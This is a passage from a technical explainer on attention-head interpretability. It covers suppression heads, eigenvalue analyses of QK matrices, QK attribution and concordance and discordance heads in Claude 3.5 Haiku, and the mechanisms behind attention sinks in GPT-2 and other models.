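Suppression can therefore fail without a visible change in where the model attends. This can happen even within a single head. In the formula for head 10.7, the effect on a logit depends on both the attention weight and the vector the head reads, and two prompts can have the same weight on "Paris" but different vectors at that position. Later MLPs can also outweigh what the attention heads subtract.

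The evidence is less direct for individual heads. Rana averaged the attention weights over all heads, and the weights in the table are also averaged over layers. A single head that attended strongly to the forbidden word only in successes would barely change the average. Testing for a head like 10.7 in this model would require measuring each late head's attention to the forbidden word and its effect on that word's logit separately.

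## Heads that fire on a match and heads that fire on a mismatch

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small attends to earlier copies of the word that the model is about to predict. *The self hating attention head* (Migliarini, 2025) found that head 1.5 in the same model attends to words related to the current one but largely ignores other copies of the current word. For example, it attends from "cat" to "dog" or "horse", and from "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "Friday". When the text contains no other word from the same category, the head attends to the first token. A match in category therefore raises the head's attention score, and an exact match lowers it.

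Claude 3.5 Haiku has pairs of heads that respond in opposite ways to the same match, and the model uses them to answer yes-or-no questions.

### Related words, but not the same word

Migliarini tested head 1.5 on a prompt of shuffled words from several categories, such as colours, animals and numbers. He expected each word to attend to other words in its category but not to copies of itself. A head's score was the average of −log P, where P is the share of a word's attention that went to the expected tokens. A perfect score is zero, and a head that always put half its attention on the expected tokens would score 0.69. Head 1.5 scored far better than the other heads in the model.

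A layer 1 head receives input from the token embedding, the position embedding, the layer 0 attention heads and the first MLP. Migliarini replaced each of these with its average to see which ones the pattern depends on. The token embedding and the first MLP mattered, while the position embedding and the layer 0 heads made almost no difference.

Head 1.5 therefore can't rely on the mechanism used in the IOI task, where earlier heads detect that a name occurs twice and pass that information on. Its low score for a repeated word comes from the word's own vector and the head's weights.

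It also means we can calculate the head's score for any two words without a text. Migliarini represented each token in the vocabulary as the sum of its embedding and the first MLP's output for it, then scored every pair. The highest-scoring tokens for "red" were other colours in various spellings, and did not include "red" or "RED". Similarly, "east" does not attend to "East" or "Eastern", so the penalty extends to variants of a word. The average score peaked at a cosine similarity of about 0.95 and was lower for pairs that were even more alike. Few pairs are that similar, so the exact location of the peak is uncertain.

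Two parts of a QK matrix could produce this pattern, as in this invented head. One part adds 6 when two words share a category, and the other subtracts 5 when they are the same word. A related word scores 6, the same word scores 6 − 5 = 1, and an unrelated word scores 0. The query token is "cat", which can also attend to itself, and the first token of the text scores 3.

| Case | Weight on "dog" | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "blue" | Weight on first token | Head fires on |
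|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | "dog" |
| Both parts, no "dog" in the text | – | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.84 | first token |
| Without the −5 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.02 | nothing |
| Without the −5, no "dog" in the text | – | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.05 | "cat" |

Without the −5, "cat" would compete with the words related to it, because a word always shares a category with itself. If the text had no related word, the head would fire on "cat" instead of falling back to the first token.

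### Why the head needs a negative direction

Write x for the vector of "cat" and y for that of "dog". If each word attends more to the other than to itself, then

xᵀMy > xᵀMx and yᵀMx > yᵀMy

Adding the two conditions and moving everything to one side gives

(x − y)ᵀM(x − y) < 0

So the difference between the two words, x − y, must have a negative score with itself. Anything the words share cancels in x − y, so the head can still give a shared category a positive score. In the invented head, the difference between "cat" and "dog" contains only the two word identities, and its score with itself is −5 − 5 = −10.

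A head that uses the same matrix for queries and keys cannot give a vector a negative score with itself, because that score is the squared length of the query. *Your Query Is My Key* (2026) calls this limit a "sign wall" and describes a partial repair, inserting a fixed matrix between the two projections. That matrix makes every vector's score with itself exactly zero, so the score still cannot be negative.

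Migliarini explained the behaviour of head 1.5 in terms of eigenvalues. Any matrix M splits into a symmetric part S and an antisymmetric part, and the antisymmetric part adds nothing to a token's score with itself. In head 1.5, S alone was enough to reproduce the pattern. Its eigenvalues λᵢ and eigenvectors pᵢ give a token's score with itself as

xᵀMx = xᵀSx = Σᵢ λᵢ(pᵢ·x)²

The squares are never negative, so each term takes its sign from its eigenvalue. A word whose vector lies mostly along directions with negative eigenvalues gets a low score with itself. Migliarini found that 33 of 64 eigenvalues were negative and suggested that the negative ones make the head avoid repeated words.

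The number of negative eigenvalues turns out to be uninformative. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, examined 9,512 heads in 14 language models and found that in every one, exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues of S were negative. GPT-2 small has 64 of each sign per head. Migliarini had counted only the 64 largest by absolute value. The even split follows from the way a head computes its scores. Leaving out biases, a token's score with itself is

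(Qx)·(Kx) = ¼|Qx + Kx|² − ¼|Qx − Kx|²

In GPT-2 small, each squared length is a sum of 64 squares, so there are 64 positive and 64 negative squares. O'Desky proves that the eigenvalues split the same way whenever the query and key matrices have no redundancy between them.

Heads can differ in the size of their eigenvalues. By O'Desky's measure, the positive eigenvalues are larger in 37% of GPT-2 small's heads, the negative ones are larger in 29%, and the two are roughly balanced in the rest. Across all 14 models, the positive ones are larger in 57% of heads and the negative ones in 14%. These sizes do not determine what a head does, because the effect also depends on where the words' vectors lie. O'Desky also cautions that these measures do not identify what a head computes.

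Migliarini also multiplied the negative eigenvalues by a factor α and recalculated the scores. As α fell from 1.1 to 0 and then to −0.5, words scored higher with themselves, while words in the same category still scored highly with one another. The first result follows from the formula above, because lowering α can never lower a word's score with itself. The second is more informative because it suggests that the head detects shared categories and identical words along partly separate directions. The test used scores calculated from the weights, so it does not show how the penalty affects the model's predictions.

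### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Head 1.5 is unusually easy to analyse because its input depends almost entirely on the word. In later layers, a token's vector also contains information from the rest of the text, so a list of scores between words no longer describes the head.

In *Progress on Attention*, an early account of Anthropic's work on this problem, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that their biggest remaining question was why models attend where they do. They had tried to learn pairs of query and key features whose contributions would add up to a head's scores. About a thousand pairs, all related to repeated patterns in the text, accounted for nearly all of the method's ability to reproduce the model's attention. When they trained the pairs on several heads at once and allowed either sign, half of the remaining pairs contributed negative scores and half positive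 ones. These tended to cancel out, with no net effect on how well the method reproduced the model's attention. A decomposition can therefore contain many negative terms that explain nothing about the head.

Kamath and colleagues took a more direct route, which they call QK attribution. They start with features that sparse autoencoders have already learned from the residual stream. At a given layer, the query token's vector x and the key token's vector y become

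x = Σᵢ aᵢfᵢ + b + e
y = Σⱼ cⱼfⱼ + b + e′

Here each f is a feature's direction, a and c are the strengths of the features on the two tokens, b is a constant bias, and e and e′ are the errors, the parts of the vectors that the features miss. Multiplying out the score gives

xᵀMy = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢcⱼ fᵢᵀMfⱼ + terms that contain a bias or an error

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature on the query token with one on the key token. Kamath and colleagues list the terms by size, with a description of each feature. The list accounts for the score well only if the error terms are small.

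Feature strengths are normally zero or positive, so the sign of a term depends on fᵢᵀMfⱼ, which is fixed by the head's weights. If "yellow" on one token and "banana" on another lower a head's score in one prompt, they will lower it in every prompt where both features are active, apart from effects of normalisation and distance. This makes feature pairs easier to interpret than slices of the QK matrix, because one slice can raise the score for some pairs of tokens and lower it for others.

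A model has many heads, so the method also has to find the ones worth explaining. For a feature on one token that affects a feature on another in the next layer, Kamath and colleagues calculate how much of the effect each head carries:

head's share = aₛ aₜ (vₜᵀWvₛ) × attention weight

Here aₛ and aₜ are the strengths of the source and target features, vₛ and vₜ are their directions, and W is the head's OV matrix. The next step is to use QK attribution to find out why the heads with the largest shares attended where they did.

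On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, for example, the important heads attended to the option "1945" because it carried a "correct answer" feature. Weakening that feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one changed the model's answer. This example depends on a positive term, but the yes-or-no questions that Kamath and colleagues studied next also involve negative terms.

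### Yellow bananas and red bananas

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when the question says red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first works out a banana's colour and then compares it with the colour in the question.

Kamath and colleagues worked backwards from the two answers. "Yes" depended on a "correct answer" feature, which in turn depended on a feature for plausible properties of things. "No" depended on a feature for false statements about equalities, which in turn depended on one for discordant statements. In both prompts, the strongest inputs came from features on "banana", many of them general noun features. These inputs differed a little between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the different answers. However, different heads carried the information in each prompt. The researchers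 call the heads in the yellow case concordance heads and those in the red case discordance heads.

Splitting the heads' scores into feature pairs shows that the same pairs have opposite effects in heads that fire on a match and heads that fire on a mismatch. The same pattern appears in sums. The model answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". In both prompts, the query token "23" has a feature for numbers separated by 5, and the heads compare this feature with the number being added.

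| Feature on query token | Feature on key token | Effect on concordance heads' score | Effect on discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Banana | Raises | Lowers |
| Red | Banana | Lowers | Raises |
| Interval of 5 | 5 | Raises | Lowers |
| Interval of 5 | 6 | Lowers | Raises |

The same heads handle both the banana example and the sums. For the sums, too, Kamath and colleagues saw no clear sign that the model first calculates the right total and then compares it with 23. The model seems to detect that 23 fits a sequence that goes up in fives, and the heads check whether the number being added also fits.

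The two kinds of head differ in what they write as well as in when they attend. Once a concordance head attends, its OV matrix turns information on "banana" into the feature for plausible properties, while a discordance head's OV matrix turns it into the feature for discordant statements.

### Opposite eigenvalues

Kamath and colleagues also noticed that the eigenvalues of the QK matrix tend to be positive in concordance heads and negative in discordance heads. Interactions between features tended to have the same signs. The eigenvalues are a useful check because they do not depend on which features are chosen.

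If v is a unit eigenvector of M with a real eigenvalue λ, then vᵀMv = λ, so two tokens that both contain v raise the score when λ is positive and lower it when λ is negative.

Suppose "yellow" and "banana" each have a coordinate of 2 along v, and "red" has a coordinate of −2. With λ = 1, yellow contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to the score for "banana" and red contributes −4. With λ = −1, yellow contributes −4 and red contributes 4. Two heads with opposite eigenvalues along a single direction would therefore give all four signs in the banana half of the table. Red can raise a discordance head's score only if its coordinate has the opposite sign to banana's, and a coordinate of zero would contribute nothing. Kamath and colleagues do not describe the geometry of these features in enough detail to confirm that the heads work this way.

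O'Desky's result is consistent with this finding because it concerns the symmetric part S, whereas Kamath and colleagues looked at the eigenvalues of M itself, which need not split evenly between positive and negative. The eigenvalues of M and S have the same sum, so if that sum is negative, the negative eigenvalues of S must have a larger total magnitude than the positive ones.

Inferring a head's role from its eigenvalues can still give the wrong answer. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models on a version of the IOI task with six names and two marker tokens. A single layer with two heads solved it perfectly. One head's output combined the two names, and the other's mostly represented the right name minus the wrong one. The second head's QK matrix had an eigenvalue of about −17.5, while the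 first head's most negative eigenvalue was −5.2. Adhikari takes this as a sign that the second head strongly suppresses attention to some tokens.

However, the model answers at a marker token, which has to attend to names. An eigenvalue describes how a vector scores against itself, so it does not directly determine how a marker scores against a name. Adhikari did not change the eigenvalue to test its effect on attention.

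### Turning "Yes" into "No"

To test their account, Kamath and colleagues took the question about a yellow banana and changed the query-side input to the concordance and discordance heads, strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature. These moderate changes made the concordance heads attend less from the colour to "banana" and the discordance heads attend more, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

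This is good evidence that the colour features determine where these heads attend, but it does not isolate the effect of the negative terms. For a concordance head, weakening "yellow" removes a positive term and strengthening "red" adds a negative one. For a discordance head, the signs are reversed. In both cases, either change alone might have been enough to produce the result.

Whether a negative term keeps a head from firing depends on the other terms in the score. Suppose a discordance head adds 5 to the score of every noun, the first token scores 3, and only these tokens compete for attention. On the yellow prompt, the head would put 0.88 of its attention on "banana" without a negative term. A term of −5 from the yellow–banana pair would cut this to 0.05, so the head would not fire. If the head did not favour nouns, "banana" would score 0 without the negative term and still get only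 0.05 of the attention, so removing the term would not make the head fire.

A decisive experiment would therefore delete only the interaction between "yellow" and "banana" in a discordance head, then check whether the head starts attending to "banana". Kamath and colleagues don't describe such a test, and researchers using their method still have to find the important negative terms by hand.

In further experiments, scaling the output of a single concordance or discordance head was enough to change the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect. Changing "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads.

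Kamath and colleagues suggest that more conditions must be met to accept an answer than to reject it. Several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one discordance head may be enough to reject it. Similarly, people can tell from size alone that 24 × 4 is not 1,023,331. A simpler possibility is that the model was more confident in its original "No" than in its original "Yes", so the "No" would take more to change even if the two kinds of head were equally strong. Comparing interventions on prompts that the model answers with equal confidence would help separate these explanations.

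### When other heads compensate

An experiment on one head can also miss an important term because other heads compensate for the change. Kamath and colleagues saw signs of this when they studied how the model repeats a name. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The heads involved attend to "Sally" partly because it is a name and partly because it carries a feature for names of aunts and uncles.

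The researchers removed that feature from the key side of a chosen set of heads and left it in place for the rest of the model. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to change roughly 3–10% of heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they held the attention of all the other heads fixed. They attribute this to heads in later layers starting to attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stop, a form of the self-repair seen in GPT-2.

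The same thing could hide the effect of a negative term. If we deleted the term and one discordance head began to fire on a true statement, other heads might offset its effect on the answer. So it is best to measure the head's own attention first, then measure the answer both with and without the other heads held fixed.

### Similar heads in open models

Kamath and colleagues point to similar results in models whose weights are public. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied how four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters judge simple calculations such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." They put a mistake in either the sum or the final sentence and asked the models whether the solution was valid.

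In all four models, the researchers found consistency heads, which attend from a digit in the final answer to the corresponding digit in the sum when the two agree. The numbers were all between 10 and 19, so the first digits always matched. One such head in Qwen-2.5-1.5B always attended between the first digits, but attended between the second digits only when they matched too. They also found heads that attended more when the numbers differed.

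Matching numbers are not necessarily correct. When the sum and the final answer contained the same mistake, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", Qwen-2.5-1.5B rejected the wrong solution and accepted the correct version in only about 12% of prompt pairs. Bertolazzi and colleagues then replaced the activity of six consistency heads with their activity on a prompt that had a mistake only in the sum. The model got much better at noticing the error, which did not happen when they replaced the activity of six random heads.

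All the models could do the sum, but the correct result became available only in later layers, after the consistency heads had made their comparison. Copying information from layer 22 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B back into layer 1 raised accuracy on these prompts by around 81 percentage points. This fits the finding in Claude 3.5 Haiku that checking an answer and calculating one are separate processes.

The consistency heads compare two numbers in the text, whereas the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku can use an association the model has learned, such as the usual colour of a banana. Bertolazzi and colleagues did not split the attention scores into terms, so their averages of attention cannot show whether a head attends more to differing digits because a match lowers its score or because a mismatch raises it.

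### Measuring the effect of one property

One way to separate these possibilities is contrastive covariance, the comparison of matching and non-matching keys that Lee and colleagues use. With k₊ for a key that matches the query q on some property and k₋ for one that does not, they calculate

ΔC = E[q k₊ᵀ] − E[q k₋ᵀ]

where E is an average over many examples. They call the two averages the positive and negative covariances. "Negative" here refers to pairs without the match, and those pairs can have high or low attention scores.

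The trace of ΔC, the sum of its diagonal entries, equals the average raw score for matching keys minus the average for the others. It is positive when a match raises the score and negative when a match lowers it. For the invented version of head 1.5, comparing related words with unrelated ones would give a trace of 6. Comparing the same word with a different word from its category would give −5, and this isolates the penalty because the category stays fixed.

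Lee and colleagues applied their method to heads they had selected for attending to matches. In one experiment, they gave Llama 3.1-8B 2,000 lists of items, each followed by a category to look for, and studied the three heads that most favoured items in that category. For each of five categories, including fruits and animals, ΔC had rank 1, so one query direction and one key direction were enough to capture the match.

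Exchanging the coordinates of two items along the five key directions moved much of the head's attention from, say, a fruit to an animal. Exchanging them along five random directions had far less effect. Some attention stayed where it was, so the head must also use properties that the key directions do not capture.

The method can also show when different parts of a score favour different tokens. Lee and colleagues gave the model a list of objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them. One set of directions represented the object's place in the list, and another represented the object itself. In one example, the first set wrongly raised the score of one box, and the second wrongly raised the score of another. Someone looking only at the attention weights could easily have missed these errors.

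Because the researcher chooses the property, contrastive covariance could measure the penalty in head 1.5 only after someone suspected it. QK attribution, by contrast, lists many interactions without requiring a hypothesis about which ones matter.

### Checking heads on ordinary text

The names "concordance head" and "discordance head" come from a few short prompts. Kamath and colleagues name each head for its role in the prompt under study and do not generally expect that to be its only role.

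Luger and colleagues built HeadVis, a tool that lets researchers check a head's behaviour on a large sample of text. It shows where a head attends most strongly, which tokens it most often connects, and which feature pairs account for a particular score. Luger and colleagues could also type in new sentences to test a hypothesis, but the public version lacks this function.

One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku shows why this is useful. Earlier researchers had found that it counts the characters in a line of text. HeadVis revealed that it also connects the parts of long words that the model splits into several tokens, and that it attends from the last three digits of a year to the initial 1. When Luger and colleagues varied the year, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not seen in either the examples or the feature pairs.

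The head that picks the right option in a multiple-choice question also has a broader role. None of its strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. It seems to attend to whatever the model has marked as relevant to what comes next, such as the right label for a piece of text or the next speaker in a dialogue. Luger and colleagues think this may be one general behaviour, but they have not described it precisely enough to test it on every example.

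Their head for countries and cities resembles a discordance head, since a country's own cities get lower scores than foreign ones. In ordinary text, the reason for a high score can be hard to see. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, 0.87 of the head's attention from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") went to the word "a". The largest feature pair, which raised the score, combined an Ivory Coast feature on the query side with a Zambian feature on "a". An earlier head had produced the Zambian feature by attending from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and copying information from it.

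Luger and colleagues tested this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other places. The weight on "a" fell to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with its capital, Lusaka. The other 51 African countries gave a median of 0.27. The weight on "a" is therefore usually higher with a different country than with the same one, but in at least half of these cases the head did not fire on "a". The mismatch explains part of the original weight of 0.87, and something more specific to Ivory Coast must explain the rest.

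HeadVis has so far helped explain one query token and one key token at a time. Luger and colleagues note that this hides any behaviour that depends on competition between key tokens. A head could attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, by giving the first kind higher scores. Head 1.5 seems to work like this. It attends to related words when there are any and to the first token otherwise.

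## The first token as the place attention goes when a head is off

Like head 1.5, heads in many models attend to the first token when no other token matches their query, and they often write almost nothing when they do. Researchers therefore commonly treat attention to the first token as an off state. On this reading, a negative term can switch a head off by lowering the other tokens' scores until most of the attention goes to the first token. But heads write something substantial when they attend to some attention sinks, so a head that attends to a sink is not always off.

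### How a head can attend and still do nothing

Because its attention weights must sum to 1, a head can do nothing only by reading from a token that has no effect. Call what the head would write if it gave a token all its attention that token's value vector. Number the key tokens from 1, and write vⱼ for their value vectors. The head's output is then

output = a₁v₁ + (1 − a₁)c

where c is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, using the weights that softmax would give them if the first token were absent. If v₁ is close to zero, the output is just c scaled down by a factor of 1 − a₁. For this reason, *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the sink as an implicit gate. From the softmax formula, the gate's opening is

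1 − a₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₁ − L)), where L = log Σⱼ>₁ exp(sⱼ)

L is the first token's threshold for firing, which combines the scores of all the other tokens.

In a hypothetical attention head, the first token has a scaled score of 6, and 100 ordinary tokens each score 0. A token that matches the pattern the head detects scores 10.

| Case | Weight on first token | Weight on match | Weight on the 100 others together |
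|---|---|---|---|
| No match in the text | 0.80 | – | 0.20 |
| Match present | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| −5 on the match only | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| −5 on the match and the 100 others | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| +5 on the first token | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

The match needs a score above about 6.2 to get more attention than the first token and the 100 others combined, mostly because of the first token. A negative term on the match alone is enough to bring its score below that threshold. The last two rows are identical because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

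To keep the head off, the first token's score also has to rise relative to the others as the text gets longer. With 1,000 ordinary tokens and no match, the first token's weight would fall from 0.80 to 0.29. To bring the weight back to 0.80, the first token would need a score of about 8.3, or the other tokens' scores would have to fall by 2.3. A negative term shared by all the ordinary tokens could therefore help keep a head off in a long text, even though it would not change their weights relative to each other.

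A high score is only half of the off state, because the head must also find little to copy. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, derive how small the sink's value vector has to be. Suppose the sink gets at least 1 − ε of the attention weight, the head's output has a length of at most δ, and no value vector is longer than V. Then

length of the sink's value vector ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

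The other tokens share at most ε of the weight, so they can cancel only a limited amount of the sink's contribution. If the sink has a weight of 0.9, the output has length at most 0.05, and the other tokens' value vectors have length at most V = 1, then the sink's value vector has length at most about 0.17.

Fesser and colleagues also checked whether training finds this solution. They trained a single head on random vectors as tokens. The head had to output zero for tokens on one side of a fixed direction and reproduce the rest. In every run, it learned to use a sink whose value vector was nearly zero, instead of spreading its attention so that the value vectors cancelled out. The QK matrix had one dominant slice, which is consistent with the idea that a single direction determines which tokens attend to the sink.

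*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax attention must form a sink on certain tasks in which a trigger determines what the model should do.

### Why the first token suits this role

Every later token can attend to the first one, so it is always available. The first token can attend only to itself, so its vector depends on its identity and position, not on the text that follows. Many models use the same special token at the start of every text, so this vector is always the same.

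The first token's key is a fixed point of comparison and contains no information about whether a head is needed later in the text. If a head is off at one token and on at another, the difference must come from the queries or from the keys of the other tokens.

*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) describes a model in which an MLP in layer 3 writes a very large vector at the first token, and heads attend there when they are off. The vector lies almost entirely in directions that barely affect which word the model predicts. The last few layers replace it with information for the prediction at that position. A head could therefore copy a little of this vector without disturbing the prediction, so a sink might be harmless even if its value vector is not exactly zero.

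### Control signals at the key and at the query

Franco and Crovella use the ACC method to trace attention sinks on IOI prompts to control signals. They locate these signals at the key token, which is the sink itself, in GPT-2 small and at the query token in Gemma-2 2B.

A signal in the first token's vector affects only the score that token receives as a key, so in GPT-2 small it must work by raising that score. A signal at the query token affects the scores of all the key tokens, so it can raise the first token's score, lower the others, or do both. It can also differ from one query token to the next.

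ACC uses relative attention, which doesn't distinguish between a higher score for the sink and lower scores for the content tokens. The finding for Gemma-2 2B therefore leaves open which of these turns the head off. Measuring the signal's contribution to each key token's score would answer this.

Franco and Crovella intervened in running models on signals that ACC had found. Task performance changed, although the residual vectors before and after were almost identical. This supports the method in general but is weaker evidence about sinks, because a model's answer can change without any head switching on or off.

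Franco and Crovella also report a "surprising degree of global coordination across attention heads". A signal at the first token could be one source of this coordination, since every head in the later layers can read the same signal.

### The sink circuit in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) gives the most complete explanation of a sink in GPT-2 small. It starts from u·(Kyⱼ), the amount a head's query bias u adds to or subtracts from a key token's score, whatever the query token is. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that this term is far larger for the first token than for any other, across most heads in most of the deeper layers.

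GPT-2 small adds a learned vector, the position encoding, to each token's embedding. The one for the first position leads to a sink in three steps:

1. The first layer's MLP turns the first position encoding into a vector with a few extremely large entries.
2. The key matrices of later heads convert this vector into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias.
3. The dot product of the two is large, so the first token starts with a high score for every query token.

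To isolate the position signal, Ran-Milo and colleagues passed the position encoding through the MLP without any word and added the result to the encoding. They compared this sum with the difference that the position encoding makes when a word is present. The cosine similarity was above 0.99 at the first position, and the median was above 0.82 at every position. When they included the first layer's attention heads and normalisation, the median at the first position was 0.76, so the approximation is good but not exact.

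They tested the circuit on 300 texts, each cut to 40 tokens, with 100 each from film reviews, mathematics problems and computer code. For the second half of each text, they measured the average attention weight on the first token across all heads in the fourth to eleventh of the model's 12 layers.

| Change to the model | Average weight on first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set the query bias to zero in every layer | 0.251 |
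| Give the first token the second position's encoding | 0.017 |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of the first two tokens | 0.035 |
| Swap their raw position encodings at the same point instead | 0.557 |
| Delete the first token's word embedding | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Remove all position encodings | 0.099 |
| Zero the three key-matrix columns that read the largest entries | 0.367 |
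| Zero three random key-matrix columns | 0.563 |

If these tokens had spread their attention evenly, the first token would have received about 0.034. Swapping the processed position signals reduces the first token's share to that level, and the sink moves with the signal. Giving the first token the second position's encoding leaves it with half of an even share. In GPT-2 small, then, the sink depends on the first position, and the word there makes almost no difference.

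The query bias matters less than the position signal. Without the query bias, the first token still gets more than seven times an even share of attention. Softmax then cancels all the other bias terms, so only the part of the score that depends on both tokens can make a difference, and that part must also favour the first token. The figure for skipping the MLPs is harder to interpret, because skipping all 12 also disables much of the model's other processing.

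The circuit also contains negative terms. For positions after the first, the key that comes from the position signal tends to point away from the query bias, which lowers the score of each of those tokens, whatever the query token. These terms do little to help the head choose between content tokens, because nearly all content tokens receive one. They widen the gap between the content tokens and the first token, so a content token needs a stronger match to overcome it.

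Ran-Milo and colleagues do not report how much of the gap comes from these negative terms. They compared the later positions' keys by cosine similarity, which ignores length. Before comparing the full bias terms, they shifted the values so that the lowest was zero. This doesn't change attention, but it hides which values were negative. The very large entries at the first position suggest that most of the gap comes from positive terms.

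### Models without the GPT-2 circuit

No single part of this circuit is necessary for sinks to form. Ran-Milo and colleagues cite studies that found sinks in models without query biases, models without MLPs and models without position encodings. They conclude that different architectures form sinks through different mechanisms. For example, in a model without a query bias, the query matrix could turn a feature present in every token into a constant vector, which would have the same effect as the bias.

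The evidence comes from models that each lack one of the three parts, so it does not show that a model lacking all three would form a sink. But it means that a fix aimed at the query bias, for example, may fail in other models, and that training could rebuild the sink from the remaining parts.

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), sinks became steadily more common as the length of the query and key vectors increased from 8 to 128 entries. Adding more heads of the same size had little effect. When the total number of entries across heads stayed fixed, fewer and larger heads gave stronger sinks and better predictions. The paper attributes this to larger heads being able to separate the sink's key more cleanly from the other keys, which lets them produce a large difference in score.

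*Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) tests the role of the key in four vision-language models. The experiment blocks attention to the original sink and gives another token the sink's key, while keeping that token's own value. Attention to the token rises substantially in all four models. If the token is given the sink's value instead, the attention it receives stays close to that of an unmodified control. So a token draws attention because of its key, while its value determines what the head gets from it.

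The same work uses the direction of the sink's key to control attention to ordinary tokens. If d is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the raw score of a query q and a key k splits into

q·k = (q·d)(k·d) + the contribution of the rest of k

Like a slice of the QK matrix, the first term is negative when its two dot products have opposite signs. Strengthening a key's existing component along d therefore increases attention to that key when the signs agree and reduces it when they differ. A single direction can supply both the positive term that keeps attention on the sink and a negative term that keeps it off a content token.

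### Keeping tokens from mixing too much

Ran-Milo and colleagues point to one proposed reason a model might benefit from having so many heads off, which is that sinks protect it from over-mixing. Each attention head blends information from several tokens into one. Over many layers, this can make the tokens' vectors too similar, and a small change to one token can spread to all the others. A head that attends to a sink with a small value vector leaves its query token almost unchanged, which slows the spread.

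"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" proposes this explanation and tests it in Gemma 7B. The test changes the second token of a prompt and tracks how far the change spreads to other tokens' vectors, with and without a special start token to serve as a sink. The change spread less with the sink. Removing the start token may also disturb the model in other ways, especially if the model was always trained with one, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the sink's effect.

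Larger models tend to have more layers and heads, so they have more opportunities to mix information between tokens. In Llama 3.1 405B, about 80% of heads form strong attention sinks at the first token. That is consistent with the idea that sinks form to limit over-mixing, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that most heads in a large model are specialized and not needed at most tokens.

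Over-mixing gives a reason for heads to be off, so it is compatible with the off-state reading. This explanation works only if attending to the sink adds little.

### Sinks that mark other tokens

Sinks can also form later in a text, for example at punctuation, and some of these have another function. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes a mechanism called "catch, tag, and release", in which a sink catches the attention of a group of tokens. The head then copies the same large component into all of them as a tag, and later layers use the tag to tell that group from others.

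They illustrate it with a small two-layer model that has to average the numbers after a separator. Each number x enters the model as the pair (x, −1), and the separator as (0, −t), where t is large. The first layer scores two tokens by their dot product:

- A number and the separator score x × 0 + (−1)(−t) = t.
- Two numbers x and z score xz + 1, which is much smaller.

Every number after the separator therefore attends almost entirely to the separator. The head adds t to the second entry of each of these numbers, while the second entries of the separator and the numbers before it end up near zero. In the second layer, the final token gives high scores to keys with a large second entry. It attends about equally to all the numbers after the separator and ignores the rest, so its output is close to their average. Zhang and colleagues prove that the output approaches the exact average as t grows.

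In this model, a head that attends to the sink is essential. The tag is a control signal because it determines where the head in the next layer attends but is not part of the answer.

The evidence from a real language model is less direct. In one head of Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues saw two sinks in a single prompt. The head's outputs fell into two groups according to which sink each token had attended to, and a similar grouping was still visible in layer 17. This shows that the sinks' effect persisted, but not that later layers use it.

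One experiment tested whether attention sinks depend on low-rank structure in the weight matrices by comparing three ways of removing half of a model's weights. OATS preserves that structure, while Wanda and SparseGPT do not. In one head, OATS kept a sink that the other two methods lost. Deleting the low-rank parts from one layer of the OATS model removed the sinks in another head.

The three compressed models scored about equally on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, when the prompt contained no worked examples. As the number of examples rose to five, the OATS model outscored the other two, and the SparseGPT model did not improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the sinks help the model keep the examples apart. However, these methods change weights throughout the model, so the gap could have other causes. Removing only the tag from the residual stream, without changing the weights,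 would be a better test.

Zhang and colleagues expect the off-state reading to hold for the first token, and they offer their mechanism to explain sinks that appear later and depend on the text.

### Telling an idle sink from a broadcasting one

Attention weights look the same whether or not a sink is idle, so telling the two cases apart requires examining the head's output. Fesser and colleagues distinguish no-operation sinks, which add almost nothing, from broadcast sinks, which add a similar vector to many tokens. They trained a small model on a broadcasting task in which every token had to receive a rotated copy of one chosen token. The model also learned a sink, but the sink's value vector was about as long as those of ordinary tokens. The updates to the tokens were nearly all multiples of a single vector.

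The length of the sink's value vector and the similarity of the updates also distinguished two kinds of sink in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, others had value vectors of ordinary length and added nearly the same update to every token. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* recommends a similar check for idle sinks, which is to look for a high attention weight together with a short value vector.

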